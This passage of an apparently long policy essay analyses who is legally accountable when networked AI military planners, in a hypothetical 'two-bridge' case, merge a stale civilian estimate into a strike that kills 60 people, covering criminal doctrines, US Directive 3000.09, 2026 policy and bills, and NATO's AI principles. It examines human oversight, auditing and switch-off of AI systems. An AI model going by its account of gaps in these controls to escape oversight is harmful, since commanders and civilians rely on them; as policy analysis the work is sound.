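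Lowering the standard to recklessness would have a limited effect. In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that recklessness would better capture someone who knowingly accepts the risk that an AI-assisted attack will hit civilians. Yet she concludes that most cases in which people and machines work together would fail even this test, because working with the machine changes what the people perceive. In the original two-bridge case, the screen showed a precise number and no sign of doubt, so the commander perceived no risk to accept. Jain describes the same gap for cyber attacks in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021). When a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the state of mind that the crime requires.

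Whether an officer can be charged for an omission may depend on how the crime is defined. Under the Rome Statute, the crime is launching a disproportionate attack, whether or not anyone dies, while the Protocol requires death or serious injury. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that a crime can seemingly be committed by omission only if its definition includes a result. So an officer who let the 06:00 strike go ahead without a new estimate might be easier to charge under a national law that follows the Protocol than at the ICC, provided the officer had the required knowledge and the national law treats omissions like acts.

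### Agents that coordinate and people who agree

Prosecutors can connect people who each did only part of a crime. Under joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine of the Yugoslavia tribunal, people who share a common criminal purpose and contribute significantly to it are all responsible for the crimes that carry it out. In one form of the doctrine, they are also responsible for further crimes that they could foresee and whose risk they willingly took. Co-perpetration, the ICC's version, requires an agreement or common plan between two or more people and an essential contribution to the crime by each accused.

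Both doctrines require an agreement among people. They look promising for a plan with many authors, and every contribution to the two-bridge plan was essential to the deaths. The AI planners divided the work and exchanged results in what looks very much like a joint effort, but that doesn't show that any two people agreed on anything. The officer who entered the mission, the targeting officer and the commander did share a plan, which was to hit enemy vehicles and get a supply column across a river.

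A common plan can be only partly criminal. ICC judges have accepted a plan with a lawful aim if the participants knew that carrying it out would lead to a crime in the ordinary course of events. Knowing there is a small chance that the software used an old estimate falls well short of that standard.

The result would change if two officers agreed to switch off the re-estimates because new figures kept blocking their strikes. They would have a common plan to attack regardless of civilian harm. Evidence of that agreement would probably be in their messages to each other, not in the software's logs. If they knew that the next strike would be clearly excessive, each could be guilty of it, even if one only changed the setting and the other only sent the firing order.

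### Five people in the two-bridge plan

On the original facts, none of the five people closest to the plan committed a war crime. The table lists what each person did and a change in the facts that could make them guilty of one.

| Person | Contribution | What could make it a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who entered the mission | Asked for the strike and the supply crossing | Hid the evacuation from the software so that a clearly excessive strike would pass |
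| Integrator's engineer | Left out the rule on stale estimates | Left it out in order to help such strikes pass |
| Targeting officer | Turned the schedule into a firing order | Knew that the evacuees were now on the south bridge |
| Legal adviser | Advised that 2 deaths would be proportionate | Knew that the real figure was about 60 and kept to the advice |
| Commander | Approved the plan | Knew that the expected harm was clearly excessive |

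The Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the advisers neither plan nor decide. Lehmann's conviction shows that a lawyer can be guilty of a crime for drafting criminal orders, and one who knowingly approves a criminal attack can be an accomplice. In the two-bridge case, the adviser gave a correct legal opinion based on a wrong estimate. The adviser forgot to ask how old the estimate was, which is a professional failing but not a crime.

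The officer who typed in the mission had more influence than the table suggests. A prompt that mentioned the evacuation might have led the orchestrator to check the roads. Leaving a fact out by mistake is not designing a crime, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the omission was deliberate, such as an earlier draft that included the evacuation and a message explaining why the officer deleted it.

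The integrator's legal position is the least settled. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, from the people who develop the system and the people who use it. Integrators include engineers, project managers, interface experts and lawyers. They have to understand both the developers, who may know nothing about war, and the users, who may know nothing about AI. The article is about decisions to go to war, not single strikes, and it does not discuss criminal liability. But its account of the integrators' work helps explain why criminal law is hard to apply to them.

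Integrators know about the system in general but rarely about any particular attack. The company in the two-bridge example knew that 30 percent of its test merges used stale estimates, but it did not know about the town. The Rome Statute requires that an accomplice helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a company that wanted to sell software did not have that purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that an accomplice knew of the crime and gave substantial help, but knowing the error rate does not amount to knowing of a crime.

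Integrators may also lack the power to act on what they know. Müller and colleagues warn that senior users can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who are outside consultants, so integrators may keep quiet. Suppose an engineer in the headquarters sees the old estimate beside the closed bridge at 05:40 and says nothing to the colonels in the room. The engineer knows about a particular attack, and so looks more culpable than the company's managers. A prosecutor would still have to show that the engineer had a legal duty to speak, and a contract to maintain software may not impose one.

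In his Lieber Institute article, Jenks credits Geoff Corn with the idea of prosecuting people who carelessly test or approve a weapon, which Corn calls procurement or acquisition accountability. If a new offence of this kind also covered planning software, it would apply to the managers who read the test report and released the product. That seems fairer than trying to prove the guilt of the engineer who stayed silent.

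### Carelessness and military discipline

Several people in the two-bridge case could have prevented the deaths by paying ordinary attention. Criminal law on attacks mostly does not cover such negligence, but military discipline can punish it. The Protocol requires armed forces to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict.

In the United States, article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. It need not prove that the accused foresaw any civilian deaths. A targeting officer who ignored a standing order to check the age of every estimate could be guilty even if nobody had been on the bridge.

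The duty must come from a source such as a regulation, an order or the custom of the service. If the headquarters had no rule about stale estimates, the defence would argue that the officer used the software exactly as the training course taught. Forces therefore have a practical reason to write down who checks what before they start using AI planners, because a written duty is much easier to enforce than a general expectation of care. An officer who tried hard to understand a merged plan but lacked the ability to do so is not guilty of dereliction.

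When the evidence is too weak for a trial, superiors can still reprimand officers or remove them from their posts. These measures don't normally apply to an engineer in the integrator's office, who has no military duties. The company may face other consequences, such as losing the contract or being sued.

### The argument that someone always decides

Some lawyers think existing law can handle all of this. They argue that a person decides to use force in every attack, and that the law already defines what that person must check and when a wrong decision is a crime. On this view, AI planners are one more source of information, like a map or a scout's report. If the information was wrong and the decision was honest, the deaths were an accident of the kind armies have always had.

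In an article to which Bo replies, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes an argument about autonomous weapons much like Jenks's. Heller sees no difference between a soldier's honest mistake and an accident with a machine, and thinks gaps in accountability matter only if machines make them larger. He expects machines to identify targets better than people do, which would make such accidents rarer.

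Bo accepts that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished but denies that it has to. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this happens in an ordinary airstrike. The person who prepares the target may feel the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander may believe the estimate was sound. Everyone can then conclude the fault lay elsewhere, and AI adds more possible sources of fault. Bo also warns about the opposite error. As automation took over more of the flying, pilots still tended to be held responsible for accidents. A court that insists on convicting whoever approved a plan could treat commanders the same way.

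The argument from existing law is right that a person, the commander, decided to attack the south bridge, regardless of the software involved. But that decision alone does not make the commander guilty, and on the original facts existing law acquits everyone. This result is easy to accept when nobody could have known about the fault, but harder when a company has measured and recorded it, which hardly ever happens with the mistakes of a human staff. To convict anyone of a disproportionate attack, a prosecutor would generally have to connect that knowledge to a person who took part in the attack, and in the two-bridge case the test report never left the integrator's office.

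## Whether US Directive 3000.09 reaches planning software

In the two-bridge case, no criminal rule obliged the integrator to send its test report to the commander. A policy that applies before a system enters service could have brought the report to light by requiring the force to test the planners together and an identifiable official to read the results. The United States has such a policy for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. The department wrote it with weapons such as guided missiles and drones in mind. Whether it also covers software that plans their use depends on a few definitions.

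### Rules for weapons with some autonomy

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator, even if the operator is watching and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank is too general. Within that limit, the software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and control when the weapon fires.

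Developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must design them so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's 17-entry glossary defines "operator" but not this phrase. Some of the other duties are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its data sources. The services must certify that operators are suitably trained. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander who approves a strike and the sergeant who launches it therefore both have duties, but the directive does not divide the responsibility between them.

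Testing has to be realistic and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which would cover harmful interactions between parts that work well separately. Later changes to the system require further tests. The aim is to keep "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level. That term is defined widely enough to include attacks on people the commander did not mean to target and collateral damage greater than the law of war or the commander's intent allows, and the 60 deaths on the south bridge fit it well.

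Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon allows for human judgment, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

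The review is probably the most useful part of the directive for accountability. If a reviewed weapon kills the wrong people, an investigator knows which three offices approved it and can ask what test results they saw. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some autonomous ones, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. However, officials have to document why a weapon is exempt.

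### Placing a network of AI planners

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary of military terms, which has long been one or more weapons with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient.

On the most natural reading, the directive covers none of the four programs used for the two-bridge plan. The estimator counts civilians and the route planner moves a supply column, so neither is close to being part of a weapon. The fires planner matches a weapon to a target, but the artillery battery can fire without it, because an officer can write a firing order by hand. The orchestrator produces a document, and there is a person between the software and the guns because the targeting officer turns the approved schedule into an order. If the battery fires ordinary unguided shells, the directive does not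 cover those either.

The case for applying the directive to planning software grows stronger as engineers remove the steps between the plan and the gun. Suppose the battery's fire-control computer reads the approved schedule directly, then aims and fires at 06:00. The planning software now performs part of the weapon's function, and calling it office software would be unconvincing. The directive has no test for when this happens. That is already a practical problem with programs like Maven, which handle both target selection and strike orders.

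The table applies the directive's definitions to five arrangements. The first is the original two-bridge case.

| Arrangement | Most natural classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads the plan and writes the firing order | Outside the directive | No |
| The commander picks the target, and the software times the strike and fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software picks the target, the commander clicks to approve it, and the software fires | Semi-autonomous, if approving counts as selecting | No |
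| The software picks the target and fires unless the commander objects in time | Autonomous, with supervision | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| The commander approves attacks on any enemy vehicle near the town, and the software picks which ones | Autonomous | Yes |

The third row is the hardest to classify. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". The department could reasonably treat the commander's click as the selection, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets and cue them to an operator, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. However, one could argue that the software has already selected the target when it puts it on the screen, and that the commander merely agrees.

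The definition sets no minimum time or information for that decision, so a click after four seconds affects the classification the same way as one after four hours of study. One click on a list of forty individual vehicles would probably also count as that decision. A click on "any truck of this model" would not, because a model is a type of target, not a specific group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, warns that time pressure and trust in automation turn supervision into rubber-stamping, but this would not change the classification.

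An approval click removes the review by three senior officials, but it does not satisfy the whole directive. A semi-autonomous weapon system must still allow appropriate human judgment, have an interface that trained operators understand, and pass its tests. If an approval button were the developer's only evidence of human judgment, the system would meet the definition of semi-autonomous, but the developer could still breach the policy.

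The department's promise that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" closely follows the wording of the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and whoever drafted it probably had the directive in mind. The promise is consistent with each of the first three rows of the table, so it does not show whether the directive's testing rules apply. They apply in the second and third rows but not in the first.

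Even a perfectly clear definition would separate semi-autonomous from autonomous systems in an odd place for the two-bridge plan. The enemy vehicles were a lawful target, and the commander had chosen them. The harm came from the timing of the strike and a road closure. Yet the directive expressly lets a semi-autonomous weapon decide when to fire. Software could move the strike from 04:50, before the closure, to 06:00, when 60 civilians were on the bridge, and the system would remain semi-autonomous. If the software instead switched to a second enemy column on an empty road, the system would be autonomous and need senior review because it had selected a target nobody approved, even though this change would endanger no civilians.

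Old information can also undermine a selection that a human actually made. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation has also approved those attacks. A network of planners that keeps revising a plan after approval would raise the same question much more often.

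The directive could reach planning software by one indirect route. When the three officials review an autonomous weapon, they must check that people can exercise judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". If the force intends AI planners to assign targets to autonomous drones, the reviewers have good grounds to examine the planners too. But they can do so only when the weapon needs a review and its developers have described how the force will plan with it. A planning network added two years after the drones might go unexamined, unless somebody decides that it changes the weapon's use enough to require a new review.

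### A standard without a definition

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition and is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the United States explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. "Meaningful human control", the rival phrase in international debate, is no more precise.

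Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, defends this flexibility. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies. He has a point. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff planning to strike a bridge may have hours. A rule requiring two minutes of thought per target could prevent the crew from stopping the missile in time and would still be too lax for the bridge. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any detailed AI policy to be out of date within six months.

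The drawback is that, after something has gone wrong, it is hard to show that an official failed to provide for enough judgment if nobody has stated how much the system requires. The commander of the two-bridge plan had the authority to refuse the strike and a screen showing a precise civilian estimate. Under the directive's wording, one inspector could call that an appropriate level of judgment, while another could say that no one can judge a strike properly without knowing that the estimate is two hours old and that a road has closed since.

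Horowitz's defence is stronger for weapons than for AI planners. When the directive covers a weapon, the services must write procedures and training for that system, and these can turn the general phrase into definite instructions, such as which figures an operator must check before launch. The services have no such duty for software outside the directive, however adaptable the phrase may be. An officer who approves a merged plan without checking the age of its estimates may then have broken no written rule, which makes dereliction harder to prove.

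Just Security argues that the definitions need updating rather than replacing. One reason is what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such agents would fall under the present policy, which is built around the individual weapon system. If the software that connects many weapons makes the important choices, a reviewer who studies each weapon separately could miss them.

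### What the AI principles add

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles apply more broadly than the rest of the directive. The secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020, and their wording covers the department's AI capabilities in general. The directive repeats them for weapons. They should therefore apply to a network of AI planners even if it is not part of a weapon system.

Under the first principle, the department's personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The version that Jenks quotes also makes humans responsible for "outcomes", but the directive's own text omits that word. Without it, the commander in the two-bridge case is still clearly responsible for using the software but could deny responsibility for a result that nobody in the headquarters foresaw.

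The principle makes the programme manager who accepted the planning software for the department responsible for its deployment, although criminal law hardly applies to such managers. The manager might be asked why nobody requested the integrator's test results. The principle does not apply directly to the integrator's engineers, because they are not department personnel. It also does not specify how responsibility is divided among the people who developed, deployed and used the system.

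The traceability principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit. A report showing stale estimates in 30 percent of test merges looks like the kind of documentation they should be able to obtain. It is less clear whether the commander counts as "relevant personnel". The principle also mainly concerns how the department builds and operates its AI, so a force could document its AI planners thoroughly and still keep no record of how a particular plan came about.

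Two other principles matter here. AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test them within those uses throughout their working lives. This is difficult to reconcile with platforms on which staff can build their own agents, since a sergeant may invent the use on Tuesday and rely on it on Wednesday. The department must also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the two-bridge plan, each planner did what its designers intended, so there may have been nothing for an alarm to detect unless someone had defined bad behaviour for the merge as well. (The remaining principle concerns bias.)

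The Pentagon has not finished applying these principles. In October 2026, more than six years after the department adopted them, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the Pentagon's 64 responsible-AI efforts were incomplete. The total does not show how many of the unfinished efforts concern planning software.

### What changed in 2026

The Trump administration began the year by pushing for speed. According to The Nation (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon on 9 January to become an "AI-first" war-fighting institution, and three days later launched an AI strategy built around seven projects, including Agent Network. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth also ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang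 took the order to mean that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and says the January memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment. The memo does not seem to have repealed the directive. In June the president ordered the department to update it, which would make little sense if it were no longer in force, and a defence official cited it to NOTUS as current policy that summer.

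That official described the directive as requiring a human operator in the loop whenever forces use autonomous capabilities, but it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human input if the right officials approve them. The official added that responsibility for the lawful use of "any AI tool" rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". "Any AI tool" plainly includes planning software. But "the chain of command" could mean anyone from the targeting officer to the president, so the statement rules out blaming the software without identifying who should be held accountable.

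A second change is to the joint targeting doctrine, the common procedure by which the US services find, assess and attack targets. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revision in April but not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes the report for a French-language news site. Under the existing procedure, a human operator starts each action. The revised doctrine describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a human supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from military operations. Another official repeated the department's assurance that its AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously.

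If the summary is accurate, the doctrine would make AI planners more influential without necessarily making any weapon autonomous. A planner could detect a convoy, open a target file, request a civilian estimate and match a weapon to the target before anyone asked it to. The directive would not prohibit this as long as an operator made the final target selection. Investigators could no longer count on starting with the officer who requested the plan, because there might not be one. Since the doctrine is unpublished, outsiders cannot check what supervision it requires.

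The third change was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews afterwards. The update is supposed to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify whether the new version should cover planning software.

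Its section on accountability makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" at every level of command, but only for the obligations set out in that section, which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. Those obligations do not cover civilian deaths caused by a badly merged plan. The section on assurance is more relevant to AI planners. It requires testing, and it forbids arrangements that would let a company materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. An integrator would therefore need the government's approval to change how an orchestrator merges plans, and whoever approved the change would share responsibility for it.

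Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the timetable. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

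The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text was still the latest public version of the directive, though the department could have finished an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. More recent guidance on autonomy deals with organization. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that schedules the creation of a new command for drones and other unmanned systems, due to begin operating by October 2027.

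### What Congress has proposed

Some members of Congress want a law that extends the rules to planning. The armed services committees of both chambers included provisions on military AI in their drafts of the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Senator Adam Schiff has separately proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697).

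| | Senate committee draft | House committee draft | S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Forbids using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment | Requires guidelines for AI used in operational planning and target development | Covers AI that recommends targets or courses of action, but only in a weapon system |
| Human judgment | Keeps the 2023 phrase and adds supervision and a means of stopping the system | Mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon | Gives a designated commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
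| Records | Target selection data and logic | Less specific than the Senate draft | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Status in summer 2026 | Committee finished its draft on 10 June | Committee approved it on 5 June | Referred to committee on 8 June |

The House draft covers planning software most directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would apply to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The software would not have to belong to a weapon system, so all four programs in the two-bridge plan could be covered, even the route planner if closing a road materially influences a decision to strike. But the House would leave the Pentagon to write most of the rules, and a guideline that only repeated "appropriate levels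 of human judgment" would add little.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the House provision would be a "big change". He said the department had used AI decision-support systems extensively to plan strikes in the war with Iran. A conventional planning team has built-in checks because its members bring different expertise, but it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reaches a decision. Retired general Bill Bender also favours oversight by Congress, but fears that Congress will be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improves.

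The Senate draft is more detailed about the systems it covers. According to Liang, it requires that operators be able to supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene or take manual control. The draft would turn the directive's senior review into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses. If such a repository had included planning software, other users might have learned that 30 percent of test merges had stale estimates before anyone died. The draft also gives the Pentagon's operational testing office substantial work, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. NOTUS found that the draft requires appropriate human judgment in planning but does not explain what that would look like.

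Schiff's bill goes furthest in naming a responsible person. It would require the secretary of defense to identify a designated commander for every engagement or class of engagements, who would be accountable however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The commander would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. An investigator would start with a name, but it might be that of a general far from the strike who had never seen the plan. Designating an officer in advance would not give that officer the knowledge that a war crime requires, so the designation would matter more for military discipline than for a criminal trial.

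The bill would also require a system to show its operators, in or near real time, the quality and sufficiency of its data. In the two-bridge case, this requirement could have put a warning beside the figure of 2. Testers could check whether operators have enough time to think and can reject a recommendation. But these requirements would apply only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, even though the bill mentions courses of action. They might not cover a planning network that sends its results to a human officer, just as the 2023 directive does not.

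The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select *and* engage targets without further intervention. Schiff's bill replaces "and" with "or" and adds identifying targets as a third function. Read literally, the bill would make a weapon system autonomous if it could identify a target without help, even if it never fired without permission. Yet the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous system may do. The department could use this overlap to choose whichever label required less review, or opponents could use it to demand review of nearly everything.

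None of the three proposals had become law by the summer of 2026. The Senate draft had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it, and the two chambers would still have to agree on one text. S. 4697 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The proposed records might also omit the most important evidence. A log of target selection for the two-bridge plan would correctly show that the commander chose enemy vehicles on the south bridge. But to explain the deaths, an investigator would need to know when the estimator made its forecast, when the route planner closed the other bridge, and whether the orchestrator compared the forecast with the closure. That information would have to be kept only if "decision logic" were read broadly.

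## What NATO's AI principles require of a shared plan

Congress can write rules only for American forces, but several countries may contribute to one plan. NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states, plans operations in headquarters staffed by officers from many of its members. If the two-bridge plan came from such a headquarters, American rules would cover only part of it. All the allies do share six principles for the use of AI.

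### The six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principles apply to every type of AI, so they cover planning software whether or not it counts as a weapon. The table is based on NATO's published summary of the strategy.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" |
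| Responsibility and accountability | Suitable judgment and care in developing and using AI, and "clear human responsibility" so that someone is accountable |
| Explainability and traceability | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO, by member states or by both |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing within those uses throughout a system's life |
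| Governability | Use according to intended functions, appropriate human-machine interaction, and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data |

Much of this resembles the Pentagon's principles from the year before. But the American principle on responsibility applies to the department's personnel, while NATO's version doesn't specify who it applies to. A headquarters, a member state and a contractor could each agree that clear human responsibility must apply and expect one of the others to provide it.

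The principles are a political commitment, not a treaty. NATO calls them a baseline and says they do not replace existing national or international obligations. A state that breaches the rule on proportionality has therefore broken the law even if it followed the principles carefully. An officer does not commit a crime just by ignoring a principle, but a member state could write the principles into its military orders, and an officer who neglected those orders could face discipline.

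The allies endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024, largely in response to generative AI. At the time, NATO released only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In it, NATO reaffirmed the six principles without rewording them and listed "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that merit its attention. So nearly three years after promising clear human responsibility, the allies still considered part of the question unsettled. They also aimed to increase interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, which would make plans with parts from several countries more common.

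NATO's 2021 AI principles are still in use. The 2026 investment strategy of NATO's venture capital fund, NIF (2026), has an appendix on them. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, lists no later AI strategy or principles.

### What the review board can do

In October 2022 the defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

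The board's mandate, as summarized by NATO, is mainly to produce guidance. It writes toolkits and a certification standard, and it gives the allies a place to compare methods. The standard covers how a team develops and manages an AI system. Within NATO itself, project leaders periodically assess whether their own projects follow the principles. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools.

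Under its mandate, the board has no power to block a system, investigate a death or demand a member state's records, and it must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. When the board first met, in February 2023, NATO (2023) expected the certification standard by the end of that year. NATO's 2026 timeline lists the start of that work but not its completion. In 2025 the allies agreed to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, partly by accepting more risk.

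The checks on each piece of software behind a shared plan depend on who runs it. NATO's self-assessments cover an orchestrator in a NATO headquarters, while a planner that a member state runs for its own forces is subject to whatever checks that state has chosen.

### Two nations and one headquarters

Suppose two allies, A and B, contribute to the two-bridge plan. The supply column belongs to A, whose route planner closes the north bridge from 05:00. B's fires planner schedules B's artillery to strike the south bridge at 06:00. A NATO headquarters runs the estimator and the orchestrator, and its commander approves the merged plan. As before, the estimate of 2 civilians is out of date, and 60 people die.

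All three can claim to have followed the accountability principle. A can name the officer who supervised its route planner, B can name the officer who checked the target, and the headquarters can name its commander. But none of these people was assigned to check how A's closure affected the estimate behind B's strike. The headquarters seems the natural place for that check, since it merges the plans, but the principle does not assign it to anyone.

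The principle on traceability allows verification at NATO level, at national level or both. A could thoroughly test its route planner and B its fires planner, and the headquarters could accept both sets of results without testing the planners together. After the attack, an investigator would need logs from all three. A might refuse to hand over its logs if they revealed secret intelligence about the roads. It could add that it had told its allies when and why the bridge would close, but that explanation, though accurate, did not help predict the deaths.

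Governability looks more promising because it requires people to be able to avoid unintended consequences and turn systems off. Suppose an officer at the headquarters notices the problem at 05:30 and disconnects A's route planner. A's soldiers would keep blocking the north bridge until their own commander told them to reopen it. Switching off B's fires planner would not help either, because the battery already has its firing order. Somebody with authority over the bridge or the guns would have to intervene, and in an alliance that authority depends on agreements much older than AI.

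### Authority, caveats and refusals

NATO has few forces of its own. For an operation, a member state gives a NATO commander operational command or control of particular units through a transfer of authority. The commander can assign them missions within agreed limits, but the state keeps full command, including discipline, and can take its units back. A NATO commander may therefore be able to order B's battery to fire but not have the power to court-martial its crew. This could weaken a claim that the commander had effective control over the crew, and the officers in B who can punish the crew may know little about the mission.

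A battery has a location, a crew and an officer in charge, so both sides know what B has transferred. It is less clear what A would transfer along with a route planner. A might run the software on its own servers, replace the model overnight and send the headquarters only the results. The NATO commander would then depend on the planner without authority over it. If A also kept the supply column under national command, A would decide whether to close the bridge, NATO would decide whether to strike, and no commander would have authority over both decisions.

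National caveats are restrictions that a state places on what its forces may do under NATO command. In Afghanistan, for example, Germany largely confined its troops to the north. Suppose A forbids its forces to contribute to any attack expected to kill more than 10 civilians. The staff would check this caveat before asking A's artillery to fire, but probably not before letting A's supply column cross a river. If they did check, they would find an estimate of 2 civilian deaths and proceed. A would learn only afterwards that it had helped to cause 60 deaths, and might then be held responsible, as a state, for assisting the attack.

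States can also refuse particular targets. A national representative at the headquarters, often called a red card holder, can keep that country's forces out of a strike. Governments object at a political level too. After the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, French President Jacques Chirac took credit for preventing strikes on the bridges still standing in Belgrade.

In the two-bridge case, B's representative sees a lawful target and a low civilian estimate, and has no obvious reason to refuse. A's representative may never see the target because A's forces are not attacking it. A knows about the closure and could prevent the deaths by reopening its bridge, but to do so it needs to know that the plan combines the closure with a strike on the other bridge. If the orchestrator merges the plan into one text without marking which country's system wrote each part, A cannot tell that it has a reason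 to refuse.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO already has a system that could combine contributions in this way. It bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's technology agency, NCIA, lists targeting and planning among the system's uses. A NATO representative told Janes (2025) that nine member states were using Maven by then.

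The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached this status on 22 June 2026 and has also gained full security accreditation for NATO's classified network. It can run any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that by the end of November, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, could use the system, and all 32 nations had access.

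Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who runs the project, has said it aims to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". In SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), he said that companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain had connected their software, and that he expected hundreds of staff to be building new applications by the end of the year. The means of connecting several nations' agents are therefore largely in place, though none of this shows that NATO has planned a strike with them.

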